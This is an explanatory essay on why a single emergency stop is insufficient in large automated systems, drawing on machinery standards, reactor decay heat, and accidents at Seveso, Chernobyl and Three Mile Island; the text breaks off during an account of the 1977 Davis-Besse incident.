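# Why one emergency stop is not enough: lessons from automated-system accidents of the 1970s

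## What an emergency stop is and what it must do to work

An emergency stop is a control that lets a person halt a machine or process immediately when there is danger. Most people know it as the red button on a factory machine. Operators of reactors, chemical plants and electricity grids have controls with the same purpose. In the 1970s, several of these large automated systems failed badly even though an operator could stop or override them. Engineers have studied those failures ever since, partly to learn what an emergency stop needs besides a button in order to work.

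The terms for the different ways of stopping a machine are easy to confuse, so this section explains them using a sawmill conveyor that carries logs to a chipper. A motor drives the belt, a controller starts and stops the motor as the chipper needs wood, and a hinged guard covers the rollers at the drive end. The emergency stop is a cord along the belt that a worker pulls to stop it. An emergency stop need not be a button. When asked whether only mushroom-headed buttons were acceptable, OSHA (1999), the US workplace safety agency, replied that it prescribes no design except in a few standards for particular machines.

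When a log jams the belt, the motor draws too much current and an overload device switches it off. This is a trip, a rapid shutdown started by protective equipment or sometimes by an operator. Here the device acts automatically, and it protects the motor rather than a worker whose sleeve is caught in the rollers. It may even endanger the worker, because some overload devices can restart the motor automatically. The 1999 National Electrical Code, which OSHA cites in the same letter, forbids such devices wherever an automatic restart could injure someone.

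A nuclear reactor trip is also called a scram. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Scram* defines it as a sudden shutdown, usually by rapid insertion of control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Either the automatic equipment or the operator can start it. When an operator presses a scram button, the button is the emergency stop and the resulting shutdown is the trip.

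The guard over the rollers has an interlock, a device that makes one action depend on a condition elsewhere in the machine. Under the European Union's new Machinery Regulation, the interlock on a movable guard must block the start of dangerous functions until the guard is closed, and must give a stop command whenever the guard is open. Rollers take a while to stop, so if a worker could reach them before then, the regulation also requires a lock that holds the guard shut until the danger has passed.

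Suppose a fitter needs to watch the rollers turn with the guard open. He has to override the interlock. An override is any action by an operator that replaces or blocks what the automatic system is doing. The regulation allows this through a lockable selector, which must switch off every other operating mode, let the belt move only while the fitter keeps hold of a control, restrict movement to conditions of reduced risk, and prevent the machine's sensors from setting anything dangerous in motion. These precautions make sense because an operator who can stop a controller that is making a mistake can also disable a protection that is working properly.

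An emergency stop should leave the system in a safe state, a condition in which it can stay without causing harm and without further action. For a level belt, that means standing still. A loaded belt on a slope may need a brake, since gravity may drag it backwards once the motor stops driving it. Under a US rule that appears in J. J. Keller's *Powered conveyors*, brakes that need electricity to release must engage automatically if the power fails or someone turns the control to "stop". Loss of power then leaves the belt in its safe state. Engineers call such a design fail-safe, though *Safe use of work equipment*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the more modest phrase "minimised failure to danger".

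### Why one button suits a conveyor

Washington State's administrative code requires an emergency stopping device on every conveyor. The device must stop the belt a safe distance from the hazard, control that conveyor directly, and need a manual reset. It must work without anyone having to stop other equipment first, and nobody may be able to override it from another location. Where a worker could fall onto a belt that feeds a chipper or a saw, the employer must put the stop either under the continuous control of an operator who cannot fall on and has a full view of where the material goes in, or within reach of a person sitting on the belt, so that someone who has fallen on can stop it.

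The button works here mainly because of the belt. A stationary belt hurts nobody, and anyone beside it can see whether it is moving. Any worker can stop it without asking, which loses only a few minutes' wood, and the switch acts directly on one motor.

If a worker stops one conveyor belt while the belt upstream keeps running, logs pile up where the two meet. J. J. Keller's *Where must emergency stops also known as e-stops be located* advises that all conveyors in a series should stop whenever one of them stops. The European Union likewise requires that the stop controls on machines designed to work together be able to halt all related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running. Someone therefore has to work out in advance which machines each button should stop, and this takes considerable design work on a large installation.

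### What the standards say a stop is for

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard that engineers usually call ISO 13850, defines the emergency stop as a function that a single human action sets off to avert or reduce a hazard to people, machinery or work in progress. The function includes the button, the parts that process its signal and the parts that carry out the stop. It must be available at all times and take priority over every other function in every operating mode. After someone has pressed the button, no start command may affect the stopped operations until a person resets the button, and the reset must not itself start the machine.

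ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, which designers must not use as a substitute for guards and other safety functions. The European Union calls it a backup to other safeguards, and HSE also warns employers not to treat it as a substitute. This agreement may mean less than it seems to, since HSE refers readers to European and international standards for the details, but the reasoning is easy to infer. A guard keeps a hand out of the rollers even when nobody is paying attention, while an emergency stop does nothing until someone has noticed the danger and reached the control. The belt then needs time to run down, and by that point the hand may already be in the rollers.

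An emergency stop also does not make a machine safe to work on. HSE advises that emergency stops are not a suitable means of isolation, which is a secure break between the equipment and all its energy sources. A fitter who climbs under the belt needs an isolating switch that he can lock in the off position. HSE gives the example of plastic injection moulding machines, which can hold hydraulic energy in internal reservoirs and, under certain faults, move unexpectedly. A residual hazard is any danger that remains after the process has stopped, such as heat, pressure or motion.

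Two of ISO's requirements are easy to meet on a belt and very hard to meet in a large plant. The stop must end dangerous movement without creating additional hazards or needing further intervention, and a person must be able to decide whether to press the button without considering what will happen next. A sawmill worker can pull the cord on a suspicion, but a grid operator has to think first because the stop would black out part of a city.

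ISO 13850 covers machinery, except machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The European Union makes the same exception, either because the device would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not make possible the special measures that the danger requires. The standard is also much newer than the accidents of the 1970s. The 2015 text is the third edition and replaced one from 2006. It describes what engineers now expect of an emergency stop, so it cannot show whether the plants of that decade broke the rules of their time.

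Even on a small machine, engineers and regulators can disagree about what an emergency stop may switch off. In a letter in late January 2025, HSE told manufacturers of mobile work platforms, which lift workers to a ceiling or façade, that pressing the emergency stop must not disable safety-related parts of the control system, such as overload and tilt monitoring, or the associated alarms. *HSE withdraws Emergency Stop letter* (2025) reported that HSE had withdrawn the wording by the end of February. HSE kept the principle that an emergency stop should not impair other safety functions, and International Rental News quotes it as acknowledging that the industry supported this broader intent.

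### Three ways of coming to rest

A machine can stop in different ways when someone presses the button. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A motor manual from JVL lists them, citing clause 9.2.2 of the European edition.

| Category | What happens | Power to the drives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | Off |
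| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The machine stops under control | On |

JVL's manual describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop, meaning only that the drives no longer control the motion once they lose power. A heavy roller may then coast longer than it would if the motor helped to brake it. Category 1 keeps the power on so that the motor can brake the machine, then removes it once the machine has stopped. The US electrical standard NFPA 79 uses the same three categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

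Category 2 makes sense for a robot that has to pause while a person steps into its workspace. OSHA's technical manual explains that keeping the power on lets work resume sooner and reduces wear on the electrical contactors. However, the standstill depends on continuous monitoring, so the machine needs working sensors for as long as the person is there. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a manufacturer's glossary entry, accepts categories 0 and 1 for shutdown in the event of danger but rules out category 2.

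Removing power is not always the safe choice. According to HSE, in some circumstances the power supply keeps stopped equipment safe, and isolating it could cause danger. One example is a magnetic clamp holding a heavy workpiece, and ISO mentions magnetic chucks among the equipment that may need to keep running after an emergency stop.

### Four conditions

On the sawmill belt, everything a stop depends on is in one place, within one person's reach. In a large plant these things are spread out, and each can fail while the others still work. They amount to four conditions, synthesized from requirements like those above rather than taken from any one standard.

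1. Stopping must leave the system in a safe state. HSE advises that an immediate and complete stop is not always desirable, and that halting a chemical process could create further hazards. The remedies it suggests are standby power and a safe place to divert the chemicals. The Seveso accident in northern Italy tests this condition: on 10 July 1976 a chemical reactor released a cloud containing dioxin, hours after workers had stopped the process for the weekend.

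2. Someone or something must know the system's true state. The European Commission, in its guide to the machinery rules, asks for indicators that show operators such values as speed, temperature and pressure, and also the effect of their own commands when this is not obvious. On a belt it is obvious, but a valve inside a reactor building is out of sight. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, operators misjudged the state of a reactor that had already tripped. The false alarms at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack, test the same condition from the opposite side, because on 9 November 1979 and again in June 1980 its warning systems indicated attacks that were not happening.

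3. The decision must come in time, from someone with the authority to take it. The European Union requires controls that an operator can use without hesitation or loss of time, which is a matter of where the designer puts them. Good placement does little for an operator who hesitates because he doubts that he should act, or that he may. In the New York blackout of 13 July 1977, operators could have resorted to load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid, but they did not manage it in time.

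4. The command must reach working equipment. A fault in the safety-related parts of a control system, the European Commission notes, is liable to become dangerous when somebody next needs the safety function. Until then a dead button looks just like a live one. HSE makes a similar point about isolation valves, whose performance may deteriorate in ways that an inspector often cannot see, and recommends periodic checks. Designers can also duplicate the vital parts, and the Commission suggests using different technologies for the duplicates, to guard against common-cause failure, in which one event or defect disables several safeguards together. The fire of 22 March 1975 at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama tests this condition, because it burned through electrical cables that served several safeguards at once.

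## Why stopping a process may not make it safe

A worker who pulls the cord on a sawmill belt can walk away once the belt stops. Larger processes are rarely safe to leave so soon, and pressing the stop button again does not help. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat for days after it shuts down. In a chemical plant, stopping may switch off the stirring or cooling that kept a reaction under control. In one Soviet reactor design, shutting down could raise the power for a few seconds.

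### Heat that a shutdown cannot switch off

A reactor gets most of its heat from fission, in which neutrons split uranium nuclei. The fragments are often unstable and release more energy as they decay. A scram stops fission within seconds, but the fragments already in the core keep decaying and producing heat, called decay heat. In a running reactor, decay heat makes up about 6 to 7% of the total power, according to *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026). That is 180 to 210 megawatts (MW) in a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat.

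Engineers often estimate how decay heat falls after a shutdown with a formula that bears the names of the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner:

$$P/P_0 = 0.0622\,[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}]$$

Here *P* is the decay heat, *P*₀ the reactor's power before the shutdown, *t* the number of seconds since the shutdown and *T* the number of seconds the reactor had been running. The fragments of a single fission release energy at a rate that falls roughly as their age to the power −1.2. A reactor that has just stopped holds fragments of every age up to *T*, and integrating over those ages gives the exponent and the two terms in the brackets.

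Suppose the reactor has run at full power for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds. One hour after shutdown, *t* is 3,600, so the first term is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. The difference is 0.162, and multiplying it by 0.0622 gives about 1% of full power. The same calculation gives these figures for other times.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat in a 3,000 MW reactor |
|---|---|---|
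| 1 second | 6.0% | 181 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 7 MW |

The scram removes about 94% of the heat almost at once. The rest falls quickly at first and then very slowly. After a day, the remaining 13 MW can still boil away nearly six kilograms of water every second, if the water is already at boiling point and at atmospheric pressure. Without adequate cooling, the core heats up until the fuel melts, as Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* explains. This happened at Fukushima in 2011. At Three Mile Island, the decay heat just after the scram was more than 130 MW, according to Jensen's *Three Mile Island Accident* (2023).

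Decay heat also depends on how the reactor ran before shutdown. The US Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) notes that a few days at full power leave much more decay heat than a few days at low power. The length of the run matters more as time passes after shutdown. By the formula, a reactor that had run for four days would produce almost as much heat after one second as one that had run for a year (5.7% of full power instead of 6.0%). After a day, it would produce less than half as much, because the long-lived fragments need time to build up.

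The formula is an approximation. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* describes this type of estimate as useful for the first few days, likely to be too high, and within a factor of two of measured values. An error of that size does not change whether an operator can turn off the pumps after an hour. Argonne also found that published versions of the formula use different constants, and that neither of the papers usually cited for it seems to contain it. *Beta-decay studies for applied and basic nuclear physics* (2020) does, however, credit Way and Wigner with the first method for estimating decay heat. Physicists now usually add up the contributions of individual fission products, using large libraries of nuclear data.

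### Seveso: a batch left for the weekend

At four in the afternoon on Friday 9 July 1976, workers at the ICMESA factory in Meda, north of Milan, began loading a chemical reactor to make trichlorophenol, an ingredient of a disinfectant for medicinal soaps. The factory belonged to Givaudan, a subsidiary of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. Cardillo, in *ICMESA di Seveso, la cronaca e le cause dell'incidente*, lists two tonnes of tetrachlorobenzene, about a tonne of caustic soda, more than three tonnes of the solvent ethylene glycol and a smaller amount of xylene. A side reaction produces TCDD, an extremely poisonous dioxin, and far more of it when the mixture gets too hot.

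Hailwood (2016), in *Seveso*, describes the intended sequence. Steam in a coil heated the mixture, first to drive off water and then to remove the xylene. Workers then distilled off the glycol under vacuum and added a large excess of cold water, which cooled the batch and ended the reaction. The operating procedures allowed a shutdown only before workers had removed any solvent, or after they had removed all of it and added the water.

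The workers stopped on Saturday morning with only 15% of the solvent removed, when the shift was ending and the plant was about to close for the weekend. Gustin (2001), in *How the Study of Accident Case Histories Can Prevent Runaway Reaction Accidents*, writes that they closed the steam valve and turned off the stirrer fifteen minutes later, at 05:00. Hailwood puts the shutdown at 06:00. Nobody started the cooling, and the hot mixture stood in the vessel for the rest of the morning.

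At 12:37 a bursting disc, a thin plate that gives way under excess pressure, ruptured. Maintenance staff heard whistling and saw vapour coming from a roof vent, according to HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*. The release lasted about twenty minutes and contaminated some 1,800 hectares, most severely in the neighbouring town of Seveso. The authorities eventually evacuated 736 people. HSE reports that many people fell ill, though no human deaths were attributed to the dioxin. Thousands of animals died, and many thousands more were slaughtered to keep the dioxin out of the food chain.

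The workers at Seveso were carrying out a routine shutdown at the end of a shift and had not pressed an emergency stop. The accident is still relevant to emergency stops, because a button that cut off the steam and the stirrer would have left the batch in the same condition.

### Why the batch heated up

Something must have started a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up a reaction that then releases still more heat. For some years the cause was a puzzle. The dangerous reaction was known to begin at around 220 °C, and the batch had been cooler than that when the workers left. (Hailwood gives its last temperature as 158 °C in one passage and 185 °C in another.)

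T. G. Theofanous proposed this explanation in 1981, which Hailwood summarises. The liquid filled only about a third of the vessel, and superheated steam had heated the wall above it to around 300 °C. That wall radiated heat onto the surface of the liquid. While the stirrer turned, it would have mixed the warm surface into the rest of the batch. Once it stopped, a thin layer at the top could reach 220 to 230 °C, hot enough to start the runaway.

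Gustin thinks the accident can be explained without the hot wall. Caustic soda and glycol react to form an unstable compound, whose decomposition speeds up as it proceeds. Laboratory samples held at 190 °C could begin to heat up after a long delay with little apparent change. Gustin suggests that in the reactor the process may already have been under way at 160 or 170 °C. He also complains that published accounts disagree about the temperature of the batch, and even about whether the steam valve leaked, which makes the question hard to settle now.

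What should have stayed on depends on which explanation is right. If Theofanous is right, the stirrer alone might have prevented the accident. If Gustin is right, the batch also needed cooling, because even a well-stirred mixture would have run away if it stayed hot for long enough, and the shutdown left it hot for hours. Either way, the cold water that the procedure called for would probably have made the batch safe.

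### How little of the plant was automatic

Lagadec, in *Le risque technologique majeur*, quotes the Italian parliamentary inquiry on how ICMESA ran the reactor. Workers controlled the process by hand and therefore only intermittently, although the company was installing a continuous system. They also operated the cooling by hand, and the plant had no automatic alarm or shutdown. Givaudan's managing director told the inquiry that the workers knew the temperature limit and knew to open the cooling taps if the batch got too hot. The inquiry replied that a company relying on manual control must make sure somebody is always there to exercise it.

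The company said it had left out an alarm because it had no reason to expect a sudden rise in temperature, not to save money. It argued that its heating method could not take the batch above 190 °C, and that the danger began at about 230 °C. Technical managers from both ICMESA and Givaudan weakened this defence by admitting to the inquiry that they had known before the accident of a 1971 paper in *Nature*. The paper had described how caustic soda and glycol could react out of control and reach 410 °C. However, the managers do not seem to have known how a batch could reach that point from a lower temperature with the steam off. HSE similarly says that the company understood the main heat-producing reaction, but that later studies found weaker ones that could also lead to a runaway.

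The effect of an alarm is less certain. Maintenance staff were on site and there were hours to act, so a bell might have brought someone in time. But if the heating began in a thin layer at the surface, a thermometer deeper in the liquid could have missed it until late. Automatic cooling would not have depended on anyone hearing a bell. The coil that carried steam could also carry emergency cooling water, but without the stirrer the liquid near the coil would have cooled well before the middle or the top. The more promising design would have started the cooling and kept the stirrer running whenever the steam was shut off, whatever the thermometer read.

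That left the bursting disc, which was there for another purpose, as the last protection. HSE says the company had set it to guard against excess pressure from the compressed air that moved materials into the reactor. A disc set to a lower pressure would have opened earlier, at a less dangerous temperature. The disc's manufacturer had recommended a second vessel to catch toxic material, but ICMESA had not fitted one. The inquiry believed that a foreman named Galante prevented an even worse disaster by intervening quickly, and that he may have been near the plant by chance.

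### The shutdown button at Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident happened on 26 April 1986, but the reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type already in service by 1975. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group explained what was wrong with the reactor's shutdown system in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7.

Water carried heat away from the RBMK's core and also absorbed some neutrons, so losing water could speed up the chain reaction. When the water boiled, steam took its place, and in some conditions the power then rose, which produced more steam.

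The control rods had a related defect. Each main rod had a neutron absorber with a length of graphite hanging below it. The graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, was there to keep water out of the channel when the absorber was up, so that moving the rod had a stronger effect. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out that water before the absorber could reach the lower part of the core. The command to shut down therefore briefly made the bottom of the core more reactive, an effect the IAEA calls a "positive scram".

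How much this mattered depended on the state of the reactor. The core was seven metres high and nearly twelve across, so large that just before the accident its upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in because the water in their narrow channels slowed them. During a test at low power, the operators had raised almost all of the rods to the top. Even rods without the graphite defect would have protected the reactor poorly from there, because an absorber has little effect when it first enters at the edge of a core.

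An operator pressed the emergency stop button at 01:23:40, according to a chronology in the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International. Three seconds later the power had passed 530 MW, up from about 200 MW when the test began. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, fuel channels then burst and dislodged the plate that supported them, above or below the core, and the control rods jammed only halfway down.

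Experts still disagree about whether the button destroyed the reactor. Soviet experts blamed the operators at an international meeting in Vienna in 1986 and did not mention the rods. Some analysts elsewhere then found that steam alone could hardly explain the power surge, and looked for another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the positive scram in 1987. Engineers had discovered it at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the chief designer had told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes that he never made.

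The IAEA group concluded that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor", but also that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. Coolant was already flowing more slowly as some of the pumps ran down, which probably added steam. A pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have added much more. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejected the pump theory in a reply in Nuclear Engineering International and blamed the design. He argued that if a reactor can explode under conditions its operators cannot avoid, the only answer is to prohibit its operation. He had an interest in clearing the operators, but by 1992 the IAEA group had also shifted much of the blame to the design.

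The group added that it does not really matter whether the positive scram was the final step, because it could have been. That seems right for anyone designing an emergency stop. The effect is well established, and only its contribution to the accident is uncertain. Italian physicists estimated the size of the effect with computer models in *Time-independent neutronic analysis of the Chernobyl accident*.

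An automatic stop would not necessarily have done better either. In 1986 the IAEA group wrote that an automatic trip the operators had blocked would have saved the reactor. The group withdrew this claim in 1992, because the trip would have inserted the same rods and might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier. After the accident, Soviet engineers modified the rods, made the scram faster and reduced the effect of steam on the reactor's power.

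### What has to keep running

The designer of a stop therefore has to decide what it must leave on. For days after shutdown, a nuclear reactor needs a way to remove heat from the core, along with instruments and a power supply that does not depend on the reactor. A batch like the one at Seveso needs stirring and cooling until it is cold. That equipment can fail too. At T2 Laboratories in Florida, where an explosion killed four people in 2007, US investigators found that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, and Hailwood notes that the cooling water system had no backup.

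Designers and managers can sometimes reduce the danger of stopping a process. Hailwood recommends planning production so that workers can finish each operation safely in the time available. At Seveso, this would have meant cooling and diluting the batch before the workers went home. Such planning helps with a planned shutdown, but an emergency can occur halfway through a batch, so the plant also needs a safe way to stop at that point.

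An accident at a Mitsui Chemicals plant in Japan in April 2012, which Hailwood also describes, shows how easily people can undo a well-designed stop. After trouble with the steam supply, staff ordered an emergency shutdown. An interlock replaced the air feeding a reactor with nitrogen and switched on emergency cooling water, while the stirrer kept running. About 70 minutes later, staff judged that the temperature had not dropped, so they released the interlock to return to the ordinary cooling water. This also stopped the nitrogen and the stirrer. The lower part of the liquid kept cooling, but the upper part had no cooling coil, and an organic peroxide there was giving off heat as it decomposed. About an hour and a half later, the decomposition accelerated and the reactor burst, killing one person and injuring 21.

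## Seeing the system's true state at Three Mile Island, 1979

The staff at the Mitsui plant undid a working shutdown because they misjudged what was happening inside the reactor. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made the same kind of mistake on 28 March 1979. Their reactor automatically shut down within about nine seconds and started emergency cooling two minutes into the accident. The operators then cut the cooling back because they thought the reactor was filling up with water. It was actually losing water through a valve that had stuck open, and part of the core melted.

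### The first thirteen seconds

Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) had supplied the reactor, Unit 2, to the local utility, Metropolitan Edison. It was a pressurized water reactor, in which water flows through the core under such high pressure that it does not boil. This primary water carries heat to steam generators, where a separate supply, the feedwater, turns to steam and drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer connects to the primary pipes. It holds water with a cushion of steam on top, which keeps the pressure steady at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the pressure rises too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens and lets some steam out.

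At about four in the morning, with the plant close to full power, the feedwater pumps stopped. Nobody knows exactly why, though Ahearne suggests in *Three Mile Island and Bhopal* that maintenance work may have disturbed the pressure in the system. The turbine tripped almost at once. The steam generators could no longer carry away the core's heat, so the primary water got hotter and expanded.

*Managing Nuclear Reactor Accidents* (Hamilton, 1980) gives the pressures that followed. After four seconds the pressure had reached 2,255 psi and the relief valve opened. The pressure kept rising to 2,355 psi, and the reactor tripped at nine seconds (eight, according to Ahearne). By thirteen seconds the pressure had dropped to 2,205 psi, at which point the valve should have closed, but it stayed open.

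Until then the plant had behaved normally for a loss of feedwater. Nobody had pressed an emergency stop, and pressing one would not have helped, because the control rods were already in the core. But the core was still producing decay heat, and it needed enough water, at enough pressure, to carry that heat away.

The reactor's design partly determined the order of events in those seconds. According to Hamilton, Harold Denton of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told a congressional subcommittee that in B&W's design a feedwater problem did not trip the reactor directly, and the relief valve opened before the reactor tripped. An ordinary loss of feedwater could therefore open a valve that might stick. The steam generators also held relatively little water. At Three Mile Island they boiled dry in less than two minutes because valves on both emergency feedwater lines were closed. An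 operator found and opened these valves after eight minutes. Hamilton judges that the delay did not make the accident much worse.

### How the operators cut off the water

With the relief valve open, the pressure kept falling. Two minutes into the accident, it reached 1,640 psi, and the high-pressure injection pumps, part of the emergency core cooling system, started automatically. They forced cold water into the reactor at about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute, which was what the reactor needed.

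The operators, however, were watching the water level in the pressurizer, which was climbing quickly. After 4 minutes and 40 seconds it reached 90%, while the pressure had fallen to 1,400 psi. They switched off one injection pump and throttled the other, cutting the flow to less than 100 gallons (380 litres) a minute, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. They also began draining water from the reactor because they thought it had too much.

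A little over an hour later, the four large pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake. The operators shut down two to prevent damage, and the other two about half an hour after that. They hoped the water would circulate naturally, but steam in the pipes prevented it. The water fell below the top of the core, which overheated, and the metal tubes around the fuel reacted with steam to produce hydrogen.

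About two hours and twenty minutes after the relief valve opened, someone stopped the leak by closing a block valve, a backup in the same line. Ahearne credits a shift supervisor who arrived two hours into the accident and worked out within twenty minutes that the relief valve was open. The witnesses were less definite. One operator attributed the idea to an incoming supervisor but also testified that the crew closed the block valve because they could think of nothing else to try.

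Closing the block valve did not end the accident, because the operators took almost another hour to restore the full injection flow and then kept it up for only 18 minutes. About ten hours into the accident, hydrogen ignited in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, and raised the pressure there by 28 psi. The operators restarted one of the large pumps around eight in the evening, and the core finally began to cool.

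In 1979 the Kemeny Commission estimated that the tubes had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods, and that temperatures in the top third or so of the core might have passed 4,000 °F (2,200 °C). It warned that nobody would know the real damage until engineers examined the core. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* now calls the accident a partial meltdown, and the reactor never ran again. The containment and other barriers held back almost all of the radioactive iodine, and the NRC says the small releases had no detectable health effects.

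The crew could have saved the core without finding the open valve. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the injection pumps would have prevented the damage if the operators had left them alone, even with the relief valve stuck open.

### A light that showed the command

A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the relief valve had closed. The light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, which meant that the control system had given the command to close. Suppose the sawmill conveyor had a lamp that went out whenever someone pulled the emergency cord. A worker at the far end could tell from the lamp that the cord had been pulled, but he would be wrong to assume that he could safely reach into the rollers, because the motor switch might have failed to stop them.

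The lamp is correct as long as the valve responds to commands. The valve normally does, so operators have no reason to distrust the lamp, and every correct reading makes them trust it more. Showing the valve's actual position requires a sensor on the valve itself. That sensor can also fail, but it can show when a command has had no effect.

The control room of the Beznau nuclear plant in Switzerland had a mechanical indicator of the relief valve's position. Operators there discovered a stuck relief valve in about three minutes, according to a comment on a newsletter by Devanney. The commenter, Mike Derivan, a former shift supervisor at a B&W plant other than Three Mile Island, cites an inquiry for the NRC and credits the indicator for the quick discovery. The plants and crews also differed, so one case cannot prove that the indicator made the whole difference, but three minutes into their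 own accident, the operators at Three Mile Island had not yet throttled the injection.

Operators can also miss a problem when the indicators show a valve's true position. At Three Mile Island, the lights correctly showed that the emergency feedwater valves were closed. Hamilton explains that red meant open and green meant closed, whichever position the valve was supposed to be in. Two green lights therefore looked normal, although the emergency pumps could deliver no water with those valves shut. A maintenance tag may also have covered one of the lights.

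The operators could also check the relief valve by the temperature of its discharge pipe. One emergency procedure treated 200 °F (93 °C) as a sign that the valve was open. Another called for closing the block valve once the pipe reached 130 °F (54 °C). But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the pipe often ran at nearly 200 °F, so a warm pipe no longer alarmed anyone. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered seeing about 230 °F that morning and took it for heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The recorded temperature reached 285 °F (141 °C).

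### Why the level rose as the water ran out

The pressurizer level misled the operators more seriously than the light, because it was the reason they turned off the water. In normal operation the level is a good measure of how much water the whole primary system contains, since every other part of the system is full and any surplus or shortage changes the level in the pressurizer. The NRC notes that the reactor vessel had no water-level instrument because the vessel was always full and one seemed unnecessary.

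This reasoning fails when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer. Steam escapes from the cushion, the pressure drops, and water from the rest of the system moves up into the tank to replace it. The falling pressure also lowers water's boiling point, from roughly 650 °F (340 °C) at 2,155 psi to roughly 590 °F (310 °C) at 1,400 psi, which was close to the temperature of the water then in the reactor. Five and a half minutes into the accident, the primary water began to boil. Steam bubbles formed in the pipes and around the core and pushed still more water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the rest of the system lost water.

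An operator could have worked out that the water was turning to steam by comparing its temperature with the boiling point at the current pressure. The control room displayed both the temperature and the pressure, but the Kemeny Commission pointed out that no instrument directly showed that the water was boiling. The operator would also have needed a reason to make the comparison. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived about 45 minutes into the accident and told the commission that he had never before seen the level so high with the pressure so low.

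### A hundred alarms

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the two operators in the control room, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The computer printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind events, and at one point jammed. Some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales. The Kemeny Commission reported that Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the plant, had recognised during the design stage that too many alarms would be dangerous, but never solved the problem. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility had changed nothing.

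Several signs pointed to a leak all the same. The operators dealt with most of them as separate problems.

| Time after the feedwater stopped | Sign | Cause | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | Alarm for high water in the sump, the pit at the bottom of the containment | Water from the relief valve had overflowed its tank | Later stopped the sump pumps, without knowing where the water came from |
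| 20 minutes | More neutrons than expected from a reactor that had tripped | Steam was displacing water in the core | Did not recognise what it meant |
| First 40 minutes | Rising temperature and pressure in the containment | Steam was escaping into the building | Turned on coolers and fans |
| Just over an hour | Violent shaking of the large circulation pumps | The pumps were moving a mixture of steam and water | Shut the pumps down |

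Staff were right to override the automatic sump pumps, even though they did not understand the accident. The pumps had started automatically and were sending radioactive water into a neighbouring building. An automatic system should have sealed the containment, but Hamilton notes that it acted only when the pressure rose by 4 psi, and this leak had so far raised it by about 2 psi. An operator worried that water of unknown origin might be radioactive, and recommended turning the pumps off.

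### What the training taught them to fear

The operators throttled the injection because they feared "going solid", which means filling the entire primary system, including the pressurizer, with water. Water hardly compresses, so without the steam cushion a small change in temperature can cause a large change in pressure, which may damage the pipes. The danger was real, and preventing it was a normal part of the operators' job. Edward Frederick, the operator who turned off the pump, told the commission that the rising level had convinced him the system would soon be solid.

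In *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*, Derivan (2014) writes that operators who did not control the injection according to B&W's rule would fail the company's certification exam. The rule was correct for a small leak in the part of the system that holds water, because the pressure and the level then fall and recover together. It was wrong for a leak of steam from the top of the pressurizer. Derivan says B&W did not train operators for such a leak because the company did not understand how the reactor would respond to one. He compares the operators to drivers whose simulator has taught them to steer the wrong way on ice, and who fail the test if they steer correctly.

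The operators wrecked the reactor by overriding the automatic system as their instructors had taught them to, based on an accurate reading. The system had started the pumps because the pressure was low, and the pressure was still low when the operators cut the flow. If they had been unable to override it, the core would very probably have survived, even though the system could not diagnose the accident.

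The accident is better evidence against letting operators turn off a safeguard because of a single reading than against giving them overrides at all. The relief valve was still open, and a person had to close the block valve. A rule that allowed operators to throttle the injection only when both the level and the pressure had recovered would have kept the pumps running and still let them prevent a solid system later.

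### The same valve at Davis-Besse

A similar accident had begun eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, another B&W plant, in Ohio. On 24 September 1977 a false signal closed a feedwater valve, and one steam generator lost its water. The pressurizer's relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, according to the NRC's *Precursor Description and Data*, a record of the incident as a possible forerunner of core damage. A relay was missing from the valve's control circuit. An operator tripped the reactor by hand. Within six minutes the primary water had reached its boiling point, and the pressurizer level went to its maximum. The pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes, according to a report in the NRC's files.

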